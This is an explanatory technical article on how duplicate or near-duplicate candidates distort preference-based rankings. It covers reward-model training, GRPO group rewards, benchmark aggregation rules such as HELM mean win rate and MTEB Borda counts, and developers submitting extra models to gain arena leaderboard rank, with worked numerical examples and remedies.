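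People's preferences vary more than models' answers do. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses that expressed different values. They also gave the same prompts to 21 models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores. On average, a set of four sampled responses had a 15% chance of including one that reflected traditional values, and a 30% chance of including one that put economic and physical security first.

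### Twenty annotators and one copy

Suppose 20 annotators rank three responses to a prompt:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | X | Z | Y |
| 5 | Y | X | Z |
| 7 | Z | Y | X |

Y beats X by 12 to 8, X beats Z by 13 to 7, and Y ties with Z. The table below gives each response's total wins, first with these three responses, then with an added copy of Z that annotators cannot distinguish from the original, and finally with a twin of Z that every annotator ranks just below it. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

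| | Three responses | Identical copy of Z added | Worse twin of Z added |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 21 | 34 | 34 |
| Y | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| Z | 17 | 27 | 37 |
| Second Z | – | 27 | 17 |

Adding an identical copy of Z puts X ahead of Y, although 12 of the 20 annotators still prefer Y to X. X gets three more votes against Z than Y does, and the copy makes that advantage count twice.

Z gets only half of the 20 votes against its identical copy. It stays five wins behind Y and falls from four behind X to seven. Z wins all 20 votes against the worse twin and moves from last place to first. An identical copy therefore changes the scores by giving comparisons with Z more weight, whereas a worse twin directly raises the score of the response it resembles. Most paraphrases are probably closer to the identical copy, while a version with a small mistake is closer to the worse twin.

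The effect of identical copies depends on Z's share of all the responses. Call this share q, and suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often. Y's average win rate is 0.1 higher than X's against X and Y, and 0.15 lower against Z, so Y leads by

0.1(1 − q) − 0.15q.

X overtakes Y once versions of Z make up more than 40% of the responses. Adding one copy of Z raises that share from a third to a half. Adding a copy each of X and Y as well would return it to a third and restore Y's lead, so duplication doesn't change the order of X and Y here if every response has the same number of copies.

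### A definition for near-duplicates

In an election, the ballots show which candidates are clones. Annotators rarely rank every response, so Procaccia and colleagues compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a program produces for each response, and call two responses approximate clones if their embeddings are very close together. This definition is useful only if annotators have similar opinions of responses with similar embeddings. Procaccia and colleagues therefore assume that the difference between any annotator's rewards for two responses is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the responses' embeddings.

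A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any list of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one always has these results:

- The new response and the one it resembles get rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition also requires the training data to match the population's true choice probabilities before and after the addition. Otherwise the rewards might change because the extra comparisons gave new information about people's preferences.

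This condition is stronger than Tideman's independence of clones in one respect, because it protects every reward, not only the winner's identity. But ε can depend on the existing responses and may be tiny, so the condition does not guarantee that any particular paraphrase is harmless.

To prove that standard training fails, Procaccia and colleagues need only one example. In it, 40% of annotators favour A, then B, then C; 30% favour C, then A, then B; and 30% favour B, then C, then A. Their choices are slightly random. Each annotator picks a response over the next one down 10 times out of 11, and their favourite over their least favourite 100 times out of 101. Overall, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. These are the Borda scores, counting each response's comparison with itself as half a win:

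| | Without a copy of C | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Fitted rewards follow the Borda order, so A has the highest reward before the copy of C is added and B has the highest afterwards. A's reward must have fallen or B's must have risen. The copy is at distance zero from C, so a smaller ε could not prevent this change in reward, and the definition fails for any δ smaller than the change.

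Developers can avoid this exact case by merging identical responses before training. Near-duplicates are harder to handle because someone must decide how similar two responses must be to count as one.

### The "Describe Paris" study

Procaccia and colleagues also tested whether clones cause trouble when the responses are real text and the reward model is a neural network. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both to write descriptions of Paris and to play the annotators, whose tastes follow the same cycle as in the proof:

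| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

For each comparison, the researchers drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, generated a new description for each, and asked one simulated annotator to choose. They collected 1,000 comparisons this way, then built a second dataset of the same size with "restaurants" as a fourth topic. This raised the share of descriptions about food from a third to a half.

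The researchers trained small neural networks on each dataset and averaged the results over 20 runs. Descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but adding restaurants put descriptions focused on art first, even though the annotators' tastes were the same in both datasets.

The study is useful because each description appears in only one comparison, which is more realistic than the theory's assumption of plenty of data on every pair. But the researchers chose the annotators' tastes and the topics to produce the problem. They point out that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might cover the topics more evenly, and that their study doesn't show how common clones are in practice.

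### Weighting responses by uniqueness

Their remedy gives less weight to responses in crowded areas. Each response y gets a weight w(y), equal to the share of the whole response space that lies closer to y than to any other response on the list. Training then multiplies the loss on each pair by the product of the two weights. If every response has its own freely adjustable score, this ranks responses by their weighted average win rate,

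Σ w(z) P(y, z), summed over every response z.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. They place three responses at its corners, then add a fourth close to one of them.

| Position of response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the newcomer | – | 0.395 |

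Most of the added response's weight comes from the response closest to it. Together the two have a weight of 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone. If all responses were weighted equally, the two would have a combined share of a half, up from a third for the original alone.

Weighted training meets the definition of robustness if annotators feel similarly about similar responses. Adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes the weights of the other responses, and the two close responses have nearly identical win rates because annotators feel nearly the same about both. If their win rates were exactly identical, splitting one response's weight between them would leave the fit unchanged. Adding the near-duplicate therefore changes any reward by at most a constant times the square root of the distance between the two responses, where the constant depends on the original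 list.

The guarantee limits how much the rewards change, but it does not always preserve their order. Suppose X, Y and Z from the 20-annotator example sit at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Y leads X by 0.006 in weighted win rate. Adding a copy of Z at (0.9, 1) puts X ahead by 0.005, because the combined weight of Z and its copy passes the 40% threshold. If the copy is at (0.99, 1) instead, the combined weight is only 38% and Y stays ahead. Even the copy at (0.9, 1) changes the lead by only about a quarter as much as it would without the weights.

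Halpern and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the chosen embedding, metric and response space, so the designer still has to decide which responses count as close. Evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that this is difficult. They used the same OpenAI embedding model as the Paris study to compare pairs of responses that answered one prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. A minority view could therefore lose weight because its wording resembles that of a common answer.

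The choice of response space can also give an odd response a large weight simply because it is far from all the others. The researchers in the Paris study used a cube with 1,500 dimensions and estimated the weights by checking which response was nearest to each of 100,000 random points. They acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer, although a narrower space gave similar results.

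### Collecting more varied responses

Developers can also reduce duplication before anyone compares the responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", instead of sampling each one separately. The chance that a set included a response with traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the chance that it included one with security-focused values rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on these sets learned people's differing values much better than models trained on separately sampled responses, even when those responses came from 21 models. The team then used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

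This is some of the best evidence on the responses that annotators see, but it mainly concerns missing answers and doesn't measure how near-duplicates change rewards. The two problems differ because weighting can correct for ten paraphrases of one answer but can't reveal how much people would have liked an answer they never saw. A direct test would add or remove paraphrases in a real preference dataset and retrain the reward model on each version.

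### Small changes in reward, large changes in behaviour

When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit to the 20 annotators' choices gives rewards of 0.27 for X, 0.34 for Y and 0 for Z. Adding the identical copy of Z changes the rewards to 0.35 for X, 0.25 for Y and 0 for both versions of Z, so none moves by more than 0.1.

Reinforcement learning can turn this into a large change in what the language model writes, through the factor e^(βr) in its ideal solution. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, interpret β as the amount of optimization pressure. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three answers a third of the time, however many wordings it uses for Z. Training then produces these shares, with Z making up the rest:

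| β | X, without the copy | Y, without the copy | X, with the copy | Y, with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 38% | 35% |
| 10 | 33% | 65% | 72% | 26% |
| 50 | 3% | 97% | 99% | 1% |

Few users would notice the difference when optimization pressure is low. But under high pressure, the model gives one answer almost every time, and which answer that is can depend on a single extra paraphrase of another answer that it almost never gives.

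The effect may not last if the developer collects new comparisons from the trained model. With β = 10, Z makes up only about 2% of the new responses, far below the 40% needed to keep X ahead of Y. A new reward model fitted to comparisons of these responses would rank Y above X again.

### Scoring a response against its own batch

Some newer training methods compare a model's responses with one another during training instead of using a fixed reward model. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) uses this approach to train image generators. A separate model picks the better image in every pair from the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This is a Borda count in which the candidates are the images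 the model has just generated.

If the judge's choices match those of the 20 annotators, Y has the highest expected win rate in a group containing X, Y and Z, at 55% against 52.5% for X. If the group contains Z twice, X has the highest, at 57% against 53% for Y. Which response training favors therefore depends on how often the model currently writes Z. A judge with one consistent ranking would avoid such reversals, but the size of the rewards would still depend on duplicates. If A always beats B, their win rates are 100% and 0% when they are the only two responses. Adding four copies of a response worse than both raises B's win rate to 80%.

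Wang and colleagues adopted win rates to solve another problem with similar responses. GRPO usually divides each response's lead over the group average by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.82 then have the same effect as scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so tiny scoring errors can drive training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *ArenaRL* that this gets worse as a model improves, because its responses become more alike. Win rates spread the scores out, but they help only if the judge can detect real differences. A judge that must choose between two paraphrases still awards a win and a loss, even if the choice is arbitrary. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by judging each pair in both orders and dropping both responses from that training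 step if the verdicts conflict.

Judging every pair takes many comparisons, so some methods compare only selected pairs. *ArenaRL* ranks responses through a knockout tournament, seeded by comparing each response with a reference answer. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with the current best, median and worst. Raw win rates would then depend on which responses each one was compared with, so the method fits a Bradley–Terry model instead. The model doesn't remove the influence of duplicates if no single set of scores fits the judge's choices.

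Another approach is to reward variety directly. Cao and colleagues add a bonus for responses whose embeddings lie far from the centre of their group. In their tests on role-playing, the trained models' responses formed 30% more clusters on average. However, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO weakens bonuses based on the distances between pairs of responses. A response that differs from the others earns a bonus but also raises theirs. Because GRPO subtracts the group average, the increase in the others' bonuses counts against that response. The bonus keeps three-sevenths of its proper weight with eight responses per group, and a third with four.

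With two responses per group, the bonus disappears, so two different good answers get the same treatment as two copies of one. Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, using a reward meant to make a model's answers match the distribution of human opinion. GRPO with two responses per question instead made the model converge on the majority's answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward and reduced the error to 0.08.

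## What happens when a benchmark ranks models by how many others they beat?

Some designers of AI benchmarks have openly chosen the Borda count, which in reward-model training is a by-product that few people intended. A benchmark scores every model on a collection of tasks, and its designers need a way to combine those scores into one ranking. They can treat each task as a voter that ranks the models from best to worst, then apply a voting rule such as the Borda count.

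### From wins to a mean win rate

A model's mean win rate (the share of rivals it beats on a task, averaged over the tasks) is its Borda score divided by the number of comparisons it takes part in. With n tasks and m models,

Mean win rate(x) = Borda(x) / (n(m − 1)).

The divisor is the same for every model, so the order is the same too, provided no two models tie on a task and every model has a score on every task.

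Benchmarks count ties differently, which can change the ranking. Suppose models X and Z tie for first on one task, ahead of Y, and tie for last on another, behind Y. If each side of a tie gets half a win, all three models finish with two wins. The definition in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024) gives neither side a win, so Y comes first. The definition Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues use in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) gives both sides a win, so X and Z tie for first.

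Missing scores cause a different problem if a model's average covers only the tasks it has taken. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6. If its developer doesn't report the third task, the model averages 0.9 and overtakes one with a win rate of 0.8 on all three.

### Why HELM adopted it

The best-known benchmark to use mean win rate is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released in November 2022. HELM's tasks, called scenarios, use different metrics. Some use the share of answers that exactly match a reference, while translation tasks use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. In *HELM Lite*, a smaller successor released about a year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues call averaging such metrics "dubious semantically", because a point on one may not be worth the same as a point on another.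 Win rates avoid this problem because they use only the order of the models on each task.

Liang and colleagues acknowledged in the same passage the drawback that a mean win rate means nothing in isolation and depends on the full set of models in the comparison. They did not discuss whether changing that set could change the order of two models as well as their scores.

### The Cohere Medium case

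*Efficient Benchmarking* shows that including a weaker model can change which model ranks first. In results from HELM version 0.2.2, which covered 37 models and 16 core scenarios, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL swapped the top two places depending on whether the weaker Cohere Medium was included.

The study's explanation is the same as for the five-voter example. A model gains on its rivals when somebody adds a slightly worse version of it. The table below is based on a small numerical case in an appendix. B has a higher average than A and beats it on two of the three tasks. C is worse than A on all three tasks but beats B on the third. D, which extends the example, is slightly worse than C.

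| Model | Scores on three tasks | Mean score | Wins, A and B only | Wins with C | Wins with C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 12, 12, 8 | 10.7 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | – | 1 | 4 |
| D | 8.5, 8.5, 8.5 | 8.5 | – | – | 1 |

Adding C produces a tie, and adding D puts A first. The mean scores of A and B stay the same throughout.

One extra model can change the order of two others only if their scores are already close. With 37 models and 16 scenarios, each model has 576 comparisons, and a newcomer can change the gap between two others by at most 16 comparisons, or just under three percentage points. HELM's leaders were often too close to separate, and neighbouring models near the top swapped places 22% of the time when the researchers resampled the benchmark. Unlike random error, which is equally likely to favour either model, adding a smaller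 sibling systematically favours the larger one.

### Why model families make this likely

*Efficient Benchmarking* argues that such cases are to be expected, because developers usually release a model in several sizes. The versions have similar training and strengths, and the largest is normally the best at everything. Later HELM results support this. In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang compared 22 models on five scenarios. In families whose model sizes are known, larger models always beat smaller ones, except that Llama's 405-billion-parameter model was worse than the 70-billion version at following instructions.

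Adding a smaller version of a model helps the original most if the smaller version beats the rival on some tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on nine of 16 tasks and loses the other seven. B's developer adds a smaller version that loses to B on all 16 but beats A on four. B then has 23 wins to A's 21. If the smaller version instead loses to both on every task, each gains 16 wins and A stays two ahead.

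Competing developers also release families of models, so the effects on the ranking partly cancel. But a developer that lists more models than its rivals can still gain an advantage, even without intending to. The first HELM Lite leaderboard listed 31 models from 11 developers. Each developer had at least two, but OpenAI had five and Google had two.

A developer could also change the ranking deliberately. *Efficient Benchmarking* describes submitting many near-copies of one's own model, each with one wrong sentence added in every scenario. If the original loses to the leader on 12 of 16 scenarios, it starts eight wins behind. The original beats each copy on all 16 scenarios, while the leader beats each copy on only 12, so every copy narrows the gap by four wins and three copies put the original ahead. The paper describes such gaming as unlikely but argues that a benchmark should reward a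 developer only for better results.

### HELM's change to mean scores

HELM Capabilities, which CRFM launched in March 2025, ranks models by mean score instead of mean win rate. Xu and colleagues explain that CRFM dropped mean win rate because it depends on which models are compared and because small variations in scores can invert ranks.

The second reason would apply even if the list never changed. Suppose ten of the 22 models score within one percentage point of one another on a task. If the lowest of them rises by one point and passes the other nine, its mean win rate over the five tasks rises by 8.6 points (nine more wins in 105 comparisons), while its mean score rises by 0.2 points.

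Averaging brings back the problem of different scales, though HELM Capabilities has less of it than the original HELM. Four of its five metrics are accuracies or close to it. The fifth, from a conversation test called WildBench, runs from 1 to 10, and Xu and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1. One WildBench point therefore counts as much as about 11 percentage points of accuracy, a convention that can't be checked against anything. A large margin on one task can also decide the ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first results with an average of 0.679, mainly because of its score on competition mathematics, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.674 and had the best scores on two of the other four tasks.

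HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Its leaderboards stay online, but CRFM will add no new evaluations, so new entrants can't reorder the older mean-win-rate tables. The order in those tables still depends on which models CRFM included.

### MTEB still counts Borda points

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, tests models that produce text embeddings. *MMTEB* (2025), the paper on its multilingual expansion, ranks models by Borda count, treating each task as a voter. It cites earlier work that found this method more robust for comparing language systems. For ties, it uses the tournament version of the count, which gives each tied model half a win. In 2026, Gordienko and colleagues cited MTEB as the most notable leaderboard to use the Borda count directly.

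MTEB also shows average scores, which can rank models differently from Borda counts. On the multilingual benchmark's 132 tasks, multilingual-mpnet-base came sixth of 12 models with 830 Borda points and an average of 52.0. Multilingual-e5-small came seventh with 784 points, despite a higher average of 55.5. Multilingual-mpnet-base had the best average of all 12 at judging whether two texts match but was weak at retrieving documents, and a Borda count doesn't measure how badly a model loses.

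Those two models are 46 points apart, so one newcomer could reverse their order if it lost to multilingual-e5-small on at least 47 more tasks than to multilingual-mpnet-base. A slightly weaker model with the same strengths as multilingual-e5-small might do that.

The MTEB leaderboard includes many related models. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) analysed its results from December 2025. For clustering French texts, the best group of six models included Qwen3-Embedding-8B, its smaller 4B version, and another developer's fine-tuned version of the 8B model. The study keeps the models fixed and varies the tasks and the method of combining scores, so it doesn't measure how related models affect the ranking. Across 15 methods, only a few models stayed consistently strong.

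The choice of which models to count also matters to readers who care about only some of them. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), the report on a small Google model, compares models with fewer than 500 million parameters but takes their Borda ranks from a count that includes models of every size. Two of the small models have identical averages, 66.3 over tasks and 62.0 over types of task, yet rank 23rd and 27th. If the large models are filtered out without a recount, they still influence the order of the small ones. This makes little difference to the conclusion about EmbeddingGemma itself, which led its size class on both averages as well as on Borda rank.

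### How far can added models change a ranking?

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured the effect on 11 benchmarks that use mean win rate. Three came from HELM, seven from HEIM (its counterpart for image generators) and one from BigCode (which tests programming).

For each benchmark they ranked the top fifth of the models on their own. They then used an optimisation algorithm to search the remaining four-fifths for the set of models whose addition would most disturb that ranking. They measured the disturbance in two ways:

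- Kendall's τ, defined here as the share of pairs that change order, so that 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal.
- Maximum rank change, which is the largest number of places any model moves, divided by the largest number possible.

The maximum rank change was at least 0.5 on more than half of the benchmarks. For HELM, where the top fifth contains 13 models, a value of 0.5 would mean that at least one model moved six places. On the HEIM benchmark for automatic ratings of aesthetics, the maximum rank change was 0.5 and Kendall's τ was 0.4. Its top fifth has about five models, so at least one model moved two places and four of the ten pairs changed order.

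Zhang and Hardt also measured diversity, meaning how much the tasks disagree about the models. They add up each model's ranks over n tasks, take the squared differences between these totals and their average, and call the sum of the squares Σ. With m models, diversity is

1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m)).

Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are random. More diverse benchmarks tended to be less stable. The correlation between diversity and disturbance was 0.61 when disturbance was measured by Kendall's τ and 0.50 when it was measured by maximum rank change.

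This may be because, by the lead-change formula, a newcomer can help B against A only on tasks where B beats A, so it has more chances to help when the tasks rank models differently. But those differences are also the reason to include many tasks, since one would be enough if they all gave the same ranking.

The correlations are only moderate, and the 11 benchmarks are not fully independent, because the seven from HEIM share the same 26 models and the three from HELM share the same 67. Zhang and Hardt also had to estimate missing scores to calculate diversity. The disturbances are at or near the worst case, since an algorithm chose the added models. They show how much the choice of models could matter, but not the likely effect of the next ordinary release.

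Benchmarks that average scores can be unstable in another way. Zhang and Hardt tested seven of them by replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task, and so reduces the task's weight in the average, without changing the models' expected order on that task. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, replacing answers this way could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs. A change that left each task's ranking intact would not affect mean win rate, just as adding models does not affect average scores. The two groups of benchmarks were therefore tested differently, and their figures don't show which rule is more stable overall.

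### Is mean win rate harder to cheat?

Gordienko and colleagues give the strongest recent argument for mean win rate. They consider a developer who trains a model on a benchmark's test questions, and ask how many tasks the developer must train on to reach first place. They assume that the list of models stays the same and that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% without affecting its other scores.

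They repeated the calculation with each model in turn as the cheat, using two sets of results. The first was the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The second was HELM's scores for 22 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The table gives the median number of tasks needed.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
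|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Head-to-head majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

Under mean win rate, a typical developer would have to train on nearly all of BIG-Bench Hard to catch the leader. Ranking by average score would require fewer tasks, because the leader's average score is further from the maximum than its win rate is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a middling model scores 50% on each of 24 tasks, the leader averages 75%, and training on a task raises the model's score there to 100%. The model trails by a total of 24 × 25 = 600 points and gains 50 per task, so it needs to train on 12 tasks to draw level. Now suppose its win rate is 50% on every task and the leader's mean win rate is 95%. It trails by 1,080 points and still gains only about 50 per task, so it needs 22.

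The advantage is smaller among models that are already near the top, where cheating is most tempting. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could take first place by training on five tasks or fewer under mean score, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under head-to-head majority. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could do so under mean score and one (5%) under mean win rate. That one must be the existing leader, which needs no training.

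Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate. As with cloning, this difficulty offers little protection in practice. They solved every case in their data exactly with standard software.

### Resistant to training, sensitive to the list

These results are compatible with Zhang and Hardt's, as Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge, because the two studies examine different changes. Training on a task can raise the cheating model's own wins, but by at most the number of rivals ahead of it on that task. Adding a model leaves existing wins unchanged but creates new ones, which the other models may not share equally. A ranking rule can therefore limit what a developer gains by training on a task and still let an added model change how the others rank.

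The longer the list of models, the more copies a developer needs to close the same gap in mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, each model has 4,506 rivals on 24 tasks, so one percentage point equals about 1,081 wins. If a model trails the leader by that much but beats it on ten tasks, each slightly worse copy of the model closes the gap by ten wins, and its developer would need 109 copies to overtake the leader. On the 37-model version of HELM, one percentage point equaled about six wins, so a single copy could be enough.

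But a long list can also contain many versions of the same model. The 4,507 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard came from only 718 accounts, and many were close variants of one another. These variants didn't change the order of the other models, because that leaderboard ranks by average score. If it had ranked by mean win rate, they could have. The usual defences against cheating look for test questions in a model's training data, so they wouldn't catch a developer who uploaded a hundred slightly different versions of one model.

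## Can a developer raise a model's arena rank by submitting other models?

An arena scores models from users' votes, which are noisy, so a developer can gain from submitting several models in more ways than on an ordinary benchmark. The developer can test many versions privately and publish only the best, get more chances at a lucky score, or change which opponents rival models face. Luck matters less as votes accumulate, but the effect of changing the opponents can remain because a Borda count depends on which alternatives are listed.

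### How votes become a rank

The best-known arena is the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. It counts each decisive vote as two wins and each tie as one win for each side (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). Arena then converts the resulting scores to the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a model with a 17-point lead should win 52.4% of the time.

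When all pairs of models appear equally often, this fit gives the Borda order, so a new model adds a term to every other model's total. Arena does not show all pairs equally often, but it promises in its published policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, to reweight the votes to correct for this. Reweighting can correct for how often each pair appears, but the ranking still depends on which models are included. The fit also adjusts for response style, so Arena's order may not match a Borda count exactly.

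Battles against models missing from the public table still help determine the scores of the models in it, according to an August 2025 entry in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Arena gives each model a unique rank and a "rank spread" based on confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper bounds exceed the model's lower bound. Suppose A scores 1,500 ± 10, B scores 1,490 ± 10 and C scores 1,470 ± 5. They rank first, second and third, but A and B each have a spread of 1 to 2 because their intervals overlap. C can only be third because its interval lies below both.

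Scores are often so close that a small gain can move a model up several places. Early in 2026, the top model on Arena beat the 20th-ranked model only 58% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first, though they chose those votes for maximum effect.

### Publishing the best of several private tests

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled battles between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard, for a total of 43.

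A variant's score depends on its quality and on luck in the votes, so a developer who publishes only the highest score selects for both. If 27 equally good variants each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants that also differed in true quality. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depended on how much variation the researchers had chosen to put in. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

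If the variants really differ, testing them helps the developer release a better model, and LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers do this. But a developer who tests 27 variants still has an advantage over one who tests a single model, and Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs. LMArena replied that any developer may test variants if the platform has capacity, and that large labs submit more models because they build more.

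Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live vision leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the platform that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, so chance alone would separate two identical copies by about 12 points on average, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a developer could benefit from this chance variation by publishing only the higher score.

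Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their intervals also overlap slightly, so it is unclear how much of the gap was real.

The part of a score due to luck shrinks as new votes come in after release. If the old votes stay in the calculation, an 11-point excess from 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 points after another 3,000, and to about one point once the total reaches 30,000.

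Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been before a published lead stopped being credible. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so 27 variants leave only as much room for luck as 5 to 19 independent attempts in the cases the study considers, depending on how similar the variants are. These figures are for benchmarks with fixed questions. On an arena, each variant gets its own votes, so luck probably varies more between variants. Even without accounting for hidden variants, Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 leads by one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard were too small to be statistically reliable.

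Private variants also give a developer more data to train on. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show what a developer would gain among human voters.

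Both sides have a commercial interest. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.

### Extra chances from noisy votes

A developer can gain from submitting extra models even if all of them are public. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* under two assumptions that favour the platform: every vote follows a single Bradley–Terry model, and every pair of models gets the same number of votes. Under these assumptions, unlimited votes would produce the correct ranking, and submitting copies of a model would not help.

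When votes are limited, each copy's score varies by chance, so submitting more copies makes it more likely that one will score unusually well. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. Each copy is also a new opponent for every other model, and the votes in those matchups change the other models' scores. This can help or hurt the developer, but the change is small when there are many models and many votes.

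In the simplest case, n developers each have one equally good model, so each has a 1/n chance of coming first. If one of them submits k copies of its model, its chance rises to k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers, submitting five copies raises that chance from 10% to 36%.

The general theorem covers developers who care about several leaderboards, such as those for cheap models or for open-weight models, which anyone can download. One more copy of a model raises the developer's expected payoff under these conditions:

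- On some leaderboards that matter to the developer, the model has a real chance of coming first.
- On each of those leaderboards, there is also a real chance that none of the developer's models comes first.
- There are enough models, and enough votes on each pair, to keep the effect of the new opponent small.

A "real chance" means a probability above some fixed threshold, and a lower threshold requires more models and votes. As votes accumulate, the winner usually becomes more certain and fewer models meet the first two conditions, so the last condition does not mean that copies become more useful with more votes.

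To estimate the gain from submitting copies, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's scores on January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality. They then simulated votes with one to five copies of each model, using each leaderboard's actual average number of votes per pair, and recorded the rank of the best copy. On the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, a single copy raised some models by about eight places on average. Each further copy also helped, but slightly less than the one before.

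Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing on any leaderboard, whereas models in the middle had many close rivals to overtake.

### Making developers choose in advance

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires developers to rank their own models. The arena fits the scores as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

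Suppose a developer submits two identical copies of a model, which by chance score 1,069 and 1,052. If the developer ranked the higher-scoring copy first, both copies keep their scores. If the developer ranked the other copy first, both get 1,052. Nobody can tell in advance which copy will score higher, so the developer's best score is equally likely to be 1,069 or 1,052, just as it would be with one copy.

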